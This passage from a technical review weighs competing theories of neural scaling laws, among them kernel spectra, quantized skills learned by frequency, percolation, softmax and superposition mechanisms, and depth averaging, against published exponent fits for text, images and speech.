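| II | σ > 0 | 1 < κ < 1+σ | κ/(1+σ+κ) | (σ+κ)/(1+σ+κ) |
| III | σ > 0 | κ > 1+σ | 1/2 | 1 − 1/(2+2σ) |
| Ib | σ < 0 | κ < 1 | 1/2 | (σ+κ)/2 |
| IVa | −0.41 < σ < 0 | κ > 1 | 1/2 | (1+σ)/2 |

In regions Ic and IVb, the spectra are even flatter and a depends on both σ and κ. Paquette and colleagues point out that a is exactly one half in three regions, which cover a large part of the plane, and suggest this may be a universal scaling law.

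The values in the γ column make that suggestion much less plausible. γ is always above 0.5 in regions II and III and above 0.29 in region IVa. The fits to text, images and audio give values between about 0.06 and 0.27, so none of these regions can describe them.

Region Ib can match the slow improvement of real models. With σ + κ = 0.36, it gives a = 1/2, α = 0.36 and γ = 0.18, nearly the measured values for text. But σ is negative there, so the total variance grows without limit as directions are added. To keep the problem well defined, Paquette and colleagues increased the number of directions in the data in proportion to the model's size and shrank the step size as both grew. A fixed collection of text has no obvious reason to gain directions whenever someone trains a larger network on it. That leaves region Ia, where a is below one half and varies with the data.

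The measured exponents also converge slowly. Paquette and colleagues ran an isoFLOP sweep on their model at the boundary between regions II and III, and two fitting methods gave a = 0.508 and 0.525, while the theory predicts 0.5. Elsewhere, the measured exponents were still drifting towards their final values after about a day of computing on one data-center chip. Paquette and colleagues take this as a warning about exponents fitted to experiments.

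### Networks that change their features

All these results concern linear models with fixed features, whereas real networks learn their features, minimize cross-entropy and use adaptive optimizers. Bordelon and colleagues tested how much feature learning matters. They measured the neural tangent kernel of a residual network that classified images from CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, as showing living or non-living things. The eigenvalues fell as i^−2.0, and the part of the task left unexplained by the first i directions fell as i^−0.15. So σ = 1 and σ + κ = 0.15, and the theory gives γ = 0.05. The lazy version of the network closely matched this value. When free to learn features, the same network improved with compute at a substantially different rate, and its kernel kept changing throughout training.

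Their reply is a second model, which Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) present in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*. It is a two-layer linear network that can strengthen or weaken its initial features as it trains but cannot create features outside their span. On hard tasks (κ < 1), the useful features keep growing stronger, which speeds up the learning of the directions that remain. The exponent for training steps rises to

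β = 2(σ + κ)/(1 + 2σ + κ)

which is nearly double the lazy value for the hardest tasks. For easier tasks the exponents do not change. The size exponent α is the same in both cases, because N features still span only N directions. Since β rises and α does not, the best model size grows faster:

a = 2/(3 + 2σ + κ)

This raises a from 0.33 to 0.48 for the CIFAR-5M spectrum. As σ approaches zero on very hard tasks, a approaches two thirds, so the theory no longer limits a to values below one half. The measured a for text is 0.51, which the lazy formula cannot produce with any positive σ.

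The tests of the new exponents varied training time, not model size. Networks with four layers and 512 units per layer, trained to fit functions on a circle, improved with time at almost exactly the predicted rates, as did networks trained on an enlarged set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M the loss first followed the prediction and then fell faster. Bordelon and colleagues suspect that other effects of nonlinear networks set in after enough training. The predicted change in a depends heavily on the assumption that a network only reweights the features it starts with. A network that built better features as it grew could also raise α, which would push a down again.

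*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) extends the theory to networks in which each feature stays near zero for a while and then appears suddenly. The wait is inversely proportional to the feature's growth rate, much as the kernel models need a time of 1/λ_i to learn direction i. When the correlations in the data follow a power law, the many sudden steps add up to a power-law learning curve with a predictable exponent. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) replaces SGD in Paquette's model with an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component and is closer to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Cross-entropy resembles a squared error near the optimum, but this is little guide to early training, when predictions are poor.

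Bi and Calhoun (2025) make the broadest claim for spectra in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*. Using kernel regression with noisy labels, they derive a data exponent of 2s/(2s + 1/b), where s measures the smoothness of the target and b the steepness of the spectrum. The formula follows only if the eigenvalues fall as i^−b, but the paper prints them as i^(−1/b). With the corrected form, b = 1+σ, and an evenly weighted target gives σ/(1+σ), the same data exponent as in Lin's theorem. Redundancy in the ordinary sense makes a spectrum steeper, as it did with the two halves of the photographs, but Bi and Calhoun call flat spectra redundant.

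One of their results is that the spectrum of a mixture eventually falls as slowly as that of its flattest component. In a model of several modalities, the modality with the flattest spectrum would therefore set the exponent for the whole. They confirmed the result about mixtures on artificial data with two components. Their extension to transformers that learn features is weaker, because they assume that the tail of the spectrum keeps roughly the same steepness during training, which a theory of feature learning ought to derive.

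*Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) raises a different doubt. It reports experiments on networks trained on three standard image datasets with cross-entropy and the Adam optimizer. The loss fell with model size and with data at about the same exponent, 0.5. The kernel's effective rank, roughly the number of eigenvalues large enough to matter, rose with model size but fell with more data, whereas in Bahri's account more of either resource brings more directions into play. Equal exponents can therefore come from different processes. The result does not refute α = β = σ, because the experiments kept one resource small while increasing the other, a regime in which Bahri and colleagues had predicted an exponent of 1.

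### Predicting exponents from two spectra

Explaining the similarity between modalities would require measuring the spectrum and the target weights for two kinds of data and calculating *a* for each before running the sweeps. The tests described above do not do this. Bahri's used digits, and Bordelon's used digits, photographs and functions on a circle. Bordelon and colleagues also trained a transformer on Wikipedia text, but they did so to show the shape of its loss curves, not to predict an exponent from a spectrum. Bi and Calhoun list the lack of validation on real datasets among their limitations.

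Inverting the feature-learning formulas shows what such a test should find. Besiroglu's exponents for text (α = 0.348, β = 0.366) require eigenvalues that fall as about i^−1.55, with κ near −0.2. The additive fit to SODA's speech models requires about i^−2.4. Two adjustable numbers can match almost any pair of exponents, so these values become predictions only once someone measures the kernels. The difference between 1.55 and 2.4 should be easy to detect. The measurement is awkward for text because the network predicts tens of thousands of token probabilities at once, each with its own weights on the kernel's directions.

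Such a measurement would also have to use the same type of network for both kinds of data, because the spectrum depends on the network as well as the data. In Bordelon's experiments on the circle, changing the activation function changed the spectrum while the data stayed the same. The eigenvalues fall as k^−2 with ReLU and as k^−4 with squared ReLU. For a hard task in the lazy regime, this lowers the exponent a from 0.33 to 0.20. The choice of activation function can thus change the exponent by more than the differences between modalities reported within single studies.

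## Skills learned in order of how often they are used

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learns in whole steps, whereas in the spectral theory it improves along every direction of its kernel at once, at different speeds. Predicting internet text takes many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. For example, continuing a conversation between two physicists takes some physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes addition. In this model, a network either has such a skill or lacks it. The paper calls each one a quantum, after Max Planck's packets of energy, and makes three assumptions.

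1. Many natural prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and a model's loss depends only on which of them it has learned.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others. A well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so its loss depends only on how many it has learned.
3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law. The k-th most used quantum has a frequency proportional to k^−(q+1), where q is positive.

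### From frequencies to exponents

Suppose that each token needs at most one quantum and that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that use it. A model with the first n quanta still pays for all the others, so its reducible loss is proportional to

Σ_{k>n} k^−(q+1) ≈ n^−q/q

With q = 1, the relative frequencies are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and doubling the number of quanta learned halves the reducible loss. Michaud and colleagues also tried a version in which a missing quantum adds more loss each time it is needed if it is rare. The loss then gains a logarithmic factor but stays close to a power law.

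The number of parameters limits n. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and

α = q

The data limit n as well. Suppose that the network needs a fixed number of examples of each quantum. The n-th quantum turns up in proportion to D·n^−(q+1) among D tokens, so the rarest one that the network can learn has rank n ∝ D^(1/(q+1)), and

β = q/(q+1)

Training in a single pass gives the same β if the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. An efficient budget brings both limits to the same n. D then grows as N^(q+1) and compute as N^(q+2), which gives

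a = 1/(q+2) and γ = q/(q+2)

The allocation exponent is close to one half when q is small and falls to one third when q = 1. Data always grow faster than parameters, because each new quantum needs no more parameters than the last but appears less often in the text. For q = 1, halving the reducible loss takes twice the parameters and four times the tokens.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the formula for β before the quanta were proposed, using a learner that only memorises. The learner sees one item at a time, each with a fixed label, and errs only on items it has never seen. The items that matter after D examples have a frequency of about 1/D, and if the frequencies follow the power law above, the error falls as D^(−q/(q+1)). Hutter wanted to explain why measured exponents are below one half, even though any model with a fixed, finite number of parameters eventually improves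 as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1). If the frequencies instead fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, and if a finite number of items are equally common, the error falls exponentially. Hutter's learner needs only one example of each item, which makes individual learning curves noisy. Michaud and colleagues require many examples, which smooths the curves, and they add the limit on parameters.

The quantization model gives the same formulas, a = 1/(2+α) and β = α/(1+α), as Lin and colleagues' theorem for linear regression with an evenly weighted target and the noisy version of the manifold theory, with q in place of σ or 4/d. An isoFLOP sweep therefore cannot distinguish these theories. They make different predictions about what happens inside the network, especially about whether it learns in steps.

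### Quanta, features and tasks

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module of the network that supplies a basic skill, such as retrieving a fact or carrying out an algorithm. A feature is smaller, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) defines it as a learned component of the network's internal representation whose activation varies with some property of the input. For example, a feature might be active whenever the current word is a number. The quantum that continues a numbered list would use this feature and others, and would also include the computation that adds one.

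A benchmark task is a set of questions chosen by people, and it need not match a single quantum. A test of school arithmetic, for example, requires quanta for reading the question, for each operation and for writing out the answer. The theory orders quanta by how often they help predict the training text, which may have little to do with how difficult or important people find them.

### A problem built to fit the theory

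Michaud and colleagues first tested their derivation on artificial data built to satisfy its assumptions. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. The answer is whether the sum of three of the last 100 bits is odd or even, with a different three for each subtask. Subtask i appears with frequency proportional to i^−1.4, so q = 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units.

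The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. It mostly dropped first on the frequent subtasks, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly as a power law. This is good evidence that many small drops can add up to a smooth scaling law.

The exponents matched less well. The theory predicts 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was 0.45. One reason is that rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected. Learning time scaled as subtask frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, which raises the predicted exponent to about 0.35. There were also only 500 subtasks, so the remaining loss fell faster than it would with an endless list, which steepened the curve. With a limited training set and several passes over it, the data exponent was again too high when q was small. Michaud and colleagues attribute this to stopping each run at its lowest average loss, before the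 network had learned every subtask it could. When they also counted the subtasks learned after that point, the number grew roughly as D^(1/(q+1)), as predicted. The exponent for model size was below q for small q and above it for large q.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

Nobody has a list of the quanta for natural text, so Michaud and colleagues tried to find one. They used seven Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the token tables. Across the first six models, loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the theory predicts that the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law in rank with an exponent of −1.08.

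"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia language model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, leaving out those the model could have copied from earlier in the passage. For each token it computed the gradient, which measures how the loss on that token changes with each parameter. Two predictions produced by the same part of the network should have gradients that point in similar directions, so a clustering algorithm grouped the tokens by the angles between their gradients. Many, but not all, of the clusters made sense. One contained continuations of number sequences. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contained the comma after phrases such as "a few moments later".

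Cluster size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider the slope very roughly compatible with −1.08. With a margin of 0.2, q could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, and a from 0.41 to 0.49. The expected slope is also uncertain, because 0.083 comes from a fit without a loss floor. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor nearly halves the exponent for Pythia, and a similar correction here would move the expected slope to about −1.15. Besiroglu's α for text would move it to −1.35. All three values are within 0.2 of the measured slope, so the measurement can't distinguish between them.

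The method may be biased. On the artificial subtasks, where the true slope was −1.4, it returned −1.1. It also requires choosing the number of clusters in advance. Since there was no principled number, the researchers drew a curve for each of many choices and measured the slope of the line that bounds them all. The measured part of that line is based on little data, because with 10,000 tokens, a cluster at rank 100 can hold at most 100 tokens and one at rank 1,000 at most ten.

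The clustering also risks circularity, because it assumes that one quantum explains each token and produces the requested number of groups whether or not the network contains discrete modules. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that quanta found after the fact often do not correspond to skills people can interpret. A stronger test would list the quanta first, count how often a body of text uses each one, and predict the exponent before anyone measured it. It would also have to include skills that a small model has not yet learned, since the loss exponent depends on how often those are used.

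### Abilities that jump and abilities that creep

The theory could explain why some abilities of language models seem to appear suddenly as the models grow, though researchers dispute whether they do. Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and polygenic if it depends on many. Performance on a monogenic task jumps when the network learns the relevant quantum. Performance on a polygenic task improves a little with each of its quanta, so progress is gradual if they are spread along the list and abrupt if they are close together.

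When a model learns a skill depends on how often the skill is used. If q = 0.35, a skill that helps to predict the training text a tenth as often as another needs ten times the tokens. It is also about 5.5 times further down the list, so it needs 5.5 times the parameters and therefore about 55 times the compute. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast abilities this way by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text.

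When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens of ordinary text through the Pythia models, the loss on some dropped at one size, as in the artificial subtasks, but the loss on most improved at several sizes. The losses were spread out, whereas they would have formed two groups if each token were simply solved or unsolved. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The theory can describe such tokens as polygenic, meaning that several skills affect the loss on them, but a token affected by enough skills looks the same as one that a network learns continuously. Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They add that some of the sharp drops could be noise, because they had only one training run at each size.

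Groups of similar tokens would give better evidence of hidden steps, because the noise averages out within each group. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average concealed. This supports the idea that the smooth curve hides abrupt changes, but it does not show that the changes come in order of how often each skill is used.

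### Two checks against fitted exponents

Published exponents can be used to test the relation β = α/(1+α) without identifying any quanta. The relation fails for text, as it did for the noisy manifold theory. Besiroglu's α of 0.35 requires β = 0.26, about five standard errors below the fitted 0.37. With 100 times the compute, the optimal increase would be 7 times the parameters and 14 times the tokens under the quantization model, but about 11 and 9 times under the fit.

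Michaud and colleagues, like Havrilla and Liao, had found some support in the exponents that Hoffmann's team first published, but the corrected fit removed it. Michaud and colleagues also compared a wider set of published exponents, which they described as too messy to settle the matter.

Speech fits the theory better. In the direct sweep by Manakul and colleagues, the best number of tokens grew as C^0.579 and the best model size as C^0.367. The theory makes these exponents (q+1)/(q+2) and 1/(q+2), so their ratio, 1.58, should equal q+1. That gives q ≈ 0.58, and hence α ≈ 0.58 and β ≈ 0.37. The additive law fitted to the same 64 runs has α = 0.68 and β = 0.44, both about a fifth higher. The ratio α/β is almost the same, 1.58 compared with 1.56, but this is not evidence for quanta, because under the additive law the ratio of the two allocation exponents always equals α/β. The theory is tested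 by comparing the fitted α with the value implied by the ratio, and the two differ by about 0.1.

The remaining gap may come from the loss floor. Larger models, of up to 4 billion parameters, had lower losses than the fitted law predicted, and one of the team's two explanations is that the true floor is lower than the fitted one. A lower floor would reduce both fitted exponents and bring them closer to the theory's values.

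Under the theory, *a* equals 1/(q+2), which is always below one half, so the theory does not allow the 0.62 that Khandelwal and colleagues estimated for audio. Their uncertainty range extends down to 0.45, however, so their result does not rule out the theory.

The theory could still fit the text results if quanta differed in how many parameters they need. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) already uses a version of the model in which each skill has its own parameter requirement, to argue that a more expressive type of network scales better. If the parameters needed for the k-th quantum grow as k^s, then α becomes q/(1+s) while β stays the same. The text exponents then require q = 0.58 and s = 0.66, which means the thousandth quantum would need almost a hundred times as many parameters as the first. Nobody has measured how many parameters individual quanta need. Rare quanta that amount to single facts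 might well need fewer than common ones such as grammar.

The theory also overstates how steeply loss rises on either side of the best model size in an isoFLOP sweep. In its basic form, the number of quanta a model learns depends only on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data. With q = 0.35, a model four times larger than the best size would have about 43% more reducible loss, because it would see a quarter of the tokens. In the additive fit to the text runs, the increase is about 12%. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can trade parameters against data.

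Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, soften this rule so that both limits matter near the point where they meet. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on repeated passes over 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The extra loss from having less data grew with model size, whereas the additive law predicts that it is the same at every size. The softened law fitted better than both the additive law and the original quantization law, and the ranking held on a second team's data. The idea that size and data limit a single stock of skills therefore seems useful where data are scarce, although the law could fit even if skills are not discrete.

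### Skills that wait their turn

The weakest step in the derivation of β is probably the claim that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim directly by training a small network with the Adam optimizer on two independent parity problems, one weighted ten times as heavily as the other. By that claim, the lower-weighted problem should have taken ten times as long to learn, but it took only about twice as long. The network made rapid progress on it as soon as it had finished learning the other.

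The proposed explanation is the optimizer. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a rare skill, which has a small gradient, is learned slowly throughout training. An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component takes steps of the same size however small the gradient is. While a frequent skill is still incomplete, its gradient determines nearly all the signs, and the rare skill makes little progress. Once the frequent skill is learned, the rare skill's gradient determines the signs, and the model learns it at full speed. Adam's behavior falls between the two.

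In the extreme case, which Liu and colleagues call the Domino model, every skill takes the same time and the skills fall one after another. The number learned is then proportional to the number of steps, so β = q = α and

a = 1/2

for every q. This matches text far better than the original model does, and it would give different modalities the same a even if their skills had very different frequencies. But it assumes that each skill is much more frequent than the next, which is not true of neighbouring skills on a power law with a small q. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500 subtasks with several settings of Adam, the exponents for the best settings mostly fell between the original prediction and the Domino one. They also varied with the settings, so part of what sets β belongs to the optimizer and not to the data.

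A second model, the Geometry model, treats each skill as a direction in the space of all parameters, instead of giving each skill its own parameters. When there are more skills than parameters, the directions overlap and interfere. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 skills with frequencies proportional to 1/i, as in Zipf's law for words. The original theory gives α = 0 for these frequencies, because q = 0. In the simulation, α was about 0.34, very close to the value for text.

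The match may be due more to the small number of skills than to the geometry. With only 1,000 skills, the frequencies of those after the first n add up to about ln(1000/n). Between n = 10 and n = 250, this sum falls with an average exponent of about 0.37, even if no skills overlap. Liu and colleagues observed their power law below 250 parameters. A simulation with many more skills would show whether the exponent holds.

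Both models, like the original, mostly treat skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* argues that this leaves out how skills build on each other. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2026) of language models saved at intervals during training, in which the models learned component tasks before the composite tasks that need them. Dependence between skills can also change the shape of a learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's learner with learning from data generated by several layers of hidden rules. For such data the error follows an S-shaped curve instead of a power law, and falls fastest once there are enough examples to infer the rules. A rare skill that depends on many common ones might then be learned later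 than its own frequency suggests.

### Where the frequencies might come from

The quantization model explains why a is below one half, but it takes q as given, so it doesn't explain why q should be similar in text, images and sound. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to derive q from percolation theory, which describes how randomly filled sites on a grid join into clusters. Each site stands for a possible input. Two neighbouring inputs are connected if the same function gives the right output for both, so a cluster is a region of data that one skill can handle. Brill assumes that how a general-purpose learner receives its data is unrelated to the structure of the world behind them, and therefore treats the connections as random.

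The quantization model and the manifold theory describe the same kind of data with different numbers of connections. When there are few connections, all the clusters are finite, and the network learns them one after another, as in the quantization model. Above a threshold, a single giant cluster contains most of the data, and the network approximates one function on it more and more finely, as in the manifold theory.

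At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law whose exponent depends only on the grid's dimension and is the same for all grids above six dimensions. The size of the k-th largest cluster falls as k^−2, so q = 1. Each cluster has an intrinsic dimension of 4, whatever the dimension of the space around it. A ReLU network should therefore learn the function on one cluster with the manifold exponent 4/4 = 1. This equals q, so the case lies on the border between the two regimes. Brill confirmed the formulas on simulated clusters, but used a nearest-neighbour method instead of a neural network.

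Unlike the original model, this one gives a reason for different modalities to agree, because it predicts α = 1 and β = 1/2, and so a = 1/3, for any high-dimensional data near the threshold. Those values are wrong for text, where both exponents are near 0.36. Brill suggests that a network's useful capacity may grow more slowly than its parameter count. If capacity grows only with network width, which rose as about the 0.39th power of parameter count in the Chinchilla models, α becomes 0.39 and a rises to 0.56. The predicted β is still too high, which Brill takes as a sign that language models could learn more efficiently from data. That interpretation makes the prediction hard to refute, because any smaller measured β counts as inefficiency.

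The model also doesn't require real data to lie near the percolation threshold. Brill argues that people choose datasets that a network can usefully learn from. Data far below the threshold would offer only isolated cases to memorise, and data far above it would have too many dimensions to learn efficiently. This is plausible, but nobody has looked for percolation clusters in real text or images.

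## Explanations that do not depend on the data

Brill's percolation model predicts the kind of agreement that physicists call universality. As water and its vapor heat up together in a sealed vessel, the difference between their densities shrinks, reaching zero at a critical temperature of 374 °C. A magnet with one preferred axis loses its magnetization at a critical temperature of its own. Close to those temperatures, the density difference and the magnetization shrink as the same power of the remaining temperature difference, although water molecules and magnetic atoms have little in common. The critical temperature and the coefficient depend on the material, but the exponent depends only on broad properties, such as the number of dimensions in which the material extends.

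Liu and Gore, who place current language models in one universality class, write the loss as

L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Here L₀ is the irreducible loss, m is the width of the network (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) and ℓ is its depth (the number of layers). The training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Data and architecture change the coefficients c, and a separate mechanism determines each exponent. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "universal" more loosely, for a single framework that describes losses, test scores and parameter norms throughout training in language and multimodal models, and the exponents can differ even where the formula is the same.

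### Training time and the softmax

A language model's last operation, the softmax, turns a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two tokens, a gap of 2 between the scores gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and a gap of 10 gives the higher-scoring token 0.99995. A network that has to make near-certain predictions must therefore keep enlarging its scores during training.

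Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied this process in a one-layer network that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" of the same shape. The student's weights soon point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's, and after that they mostly grow. One number then describes the student's progress, the standard deviation s of its scores. Suppose that the teacher is much sharper and nearly always puts almost all the probability on one token. The student then loses most on inputs where its two highest scores nearly tie. As s grows it stretches every gap, and the share of inputs that still nearly tie is proportional to 1/s, so

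L ∝ 1/s

Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s². Hence s³ grows in proportion to τ, and

s ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Halving this part of the loss takes eight times the training. The derivation assumes only a peaked target and a student that is already fairly sharp but still far less sharp than the teacher. It uses no spectrum, dimension or list of skills. If the target is flat, the student catches up quickly and the loss falls almost exponentially.

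Predictions change from flat to peaked when the spread of the scores reaches about √(2 ln n) for a vocabulary of n tokens, which Liu and colleagues put at 4.55 for language models. They took Hoffmann's irreducible loss of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the entropy of text and calculated that scores need a spread of at least 6.87 to produce predictions that sharp, so text is on the peaked side.

In a numerical check, the loss fell as s^(−1.15) and its slope as s^(−2.26), where the theory has s^(−1) and s^(−2). The two errors nearly cancel, giving a time exponent of 0.35, close to the theory's 1/3. The 1/3 exponent also held when the team gave the inputs a power-law structure, added layers, or trained a classifier of handwritten digits, the only one of these tests on natural data other than text. In Pythia's saved checkpoints, the loss curves of models of different sizes fell on one line with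 a slope close to 1/3 once the team subtracted a constant for each model. But the scores in these models stop growing partway through training, while the loss keeps falling at the same rate. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to rotation of the weights, and they have only a heuristic argument for why rotation should give the same exponent.

### More features than dimensions

A network represents a token or a concept as a direction in a space of m dimensions, and only m directions in such a space can be at right angles to one another. Language models have tens of thousands of tokens and widths of at most a few thousand, so the directions must overlap. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Three directions in a plane interfere least at 120 degrees, where the overlap of any two is −1/2 and its square is 1/4. For ν directions in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap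 is at least

(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))

which gives 1/4 for the three directions in the plane and approaches 1/m when ν is much larger than m. An active feature produces a false signal on every feature that it overlaps, and the resulting loss is proportional to the squared overlap. Doubling the width therefore halves it.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a small network to compress many features into m numbers and then restore them. They controlled the degree of superposition with a term in the optimizer that either shrank the weights or pushed them towards a standard length. With little superposition, the network stored the most frequent features and dropped the rest. If the feature frequencies followed k^−(q+1), the loss fell as m^−q, which is the quantization model's formula with width in place of parameters. With strong superposition, the loss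 fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. For power-law frequencies, the measured exponent was about the larger of 1 and 2q, so it still depends on the data when q is above one half. Token frequencies in text have q near 0, well below that threshold.

The same team examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the fitted width exponent of the loss was 0.91 ± 0.04. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that these measurements describe the output layer and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

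### Layers that average out their errors

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running total. If ℓ layers independently estimate the same correction and the network in effect averages them, the error shrinks as 1/√ℓ, like the error in the mean of ℓ measurements. Near the minimum, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead took successive small steps along a smooth path, as a numerical solver for a differential equation does, the excess loss would typically fall as 1/ℓ³.

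*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of each in the Pythia models. For 99.6% of tokens in one of the models, the middle layers each turned the internal representation by a similar small angle. Successive corrections pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path. The paper then fitted about 200 of the DeepMind runs with separate terms for width and depth, and got exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. The depth exponent is imprecise but clearly excludes 3. The paper notes that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

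Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, offer a reason for the similarity of the layers. Attention sets how much each token in a transformer draws on earlier ones, normally using a softmax to compute the weights. They trained small attention models to find the two most relevant examples in a context and average their labels. With the softmax, the reducible loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is depth, for every data spectrum they tried, because each layer could concentrate on the relevant examples. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the loss leveled off after one or two layers at a value that depended on the spectrum. On an easier task, the linear model's loss fell as a power of depth, with an exponent set by the spectrum. The result suggests that some of the dependence on spectra in earlier theories comes from studying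 linear models. Peng and colleagues tested only artificial tasks and say that the mechanism need not be universal or dominant.

### From three laws to one half

A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the sum c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ is smallest when

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

Width and depth therefore grow together, each as N^(1/3), and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). This gives α = 1/3. In a single pass over the data with a constant learning rate and batch size, τ is proportional to the number of tokens D, so β = 1/3 as well. The formulas for the best model size then give

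a = (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2 and γ = (1/3 × 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/6

The value of α depends on designers keeping the best shape. If a network grew only in width, N would grow as m², α would be 1/2 and a would be 0.4.

Different coefficients can still make the best number of tokens per parameter vary widely between modalities. If the size term is c_N/N^(1/3) and the data term is c_D/D^(1/3), that number is (c_D/c_N)³, so small differences in c_D/c_N have large effects. Yan and colleagues found that raw pixels need more than 400 tokens per parameter, about 20 times as many as text. A c_D/c_N ratio 2.7 times larger would account for that.

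Liu and Gore checked the exponents against three families of models: Pythia, Chinchilla, and Farseer, whose width and depth grow in strict proportion. Their main fits fix the exponents at the theoretical values, but they also ran fits that let the exponents vary.

| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
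| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | Tokens | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Parameters | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Tokens | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

Liu and Gore also grouped the runs by compute and found that the best size grew as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer. The agreement is good, but it depends somewhat on which runs are included. They left out 10 of the 245 Chinchilla runs and 80 of the 404 Farseer runs as too poorly trained to follow the law, and chose the cutoffs that gave the smallest standard errors. The earlier fit to the DeepMind runs, with separate width and depth terms, gave an exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 for tokens, while Besiroglu's refit gave 0.37. The true uncertainty is therefore several times larger than the quoted uncertainty.

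A more basic limitation is that all three families are text models, so the fits support exponents near 1/3 for text but cannot establish that the exponents are independent of the data.

### Random walks on graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues changed the data but kept the type of network. In their simplest experiment, each token was a node in a graph, and each sequence was a walk that moved to a random neighbor at every step. The graph had 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 randomly placed edges, or roughly 13 neighbors per node on average. Neither the frequencies of the nodes nor the probabilities of the steps followed a power law. Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still improved as a power law in both model size and amount of training data. The best exponential curve had about 7 times the squared error of the power law for model size and 24 times for data.

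The team then moved towards language in stages. It first used synthetic sequences that kept only the statistics of neighboring token pairs in web text, then sequences generated by one- and two-layer transformers, and finally the web text itself.

| Training data | α | β | a = β/(α+β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Random walks, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
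| Token pairs from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

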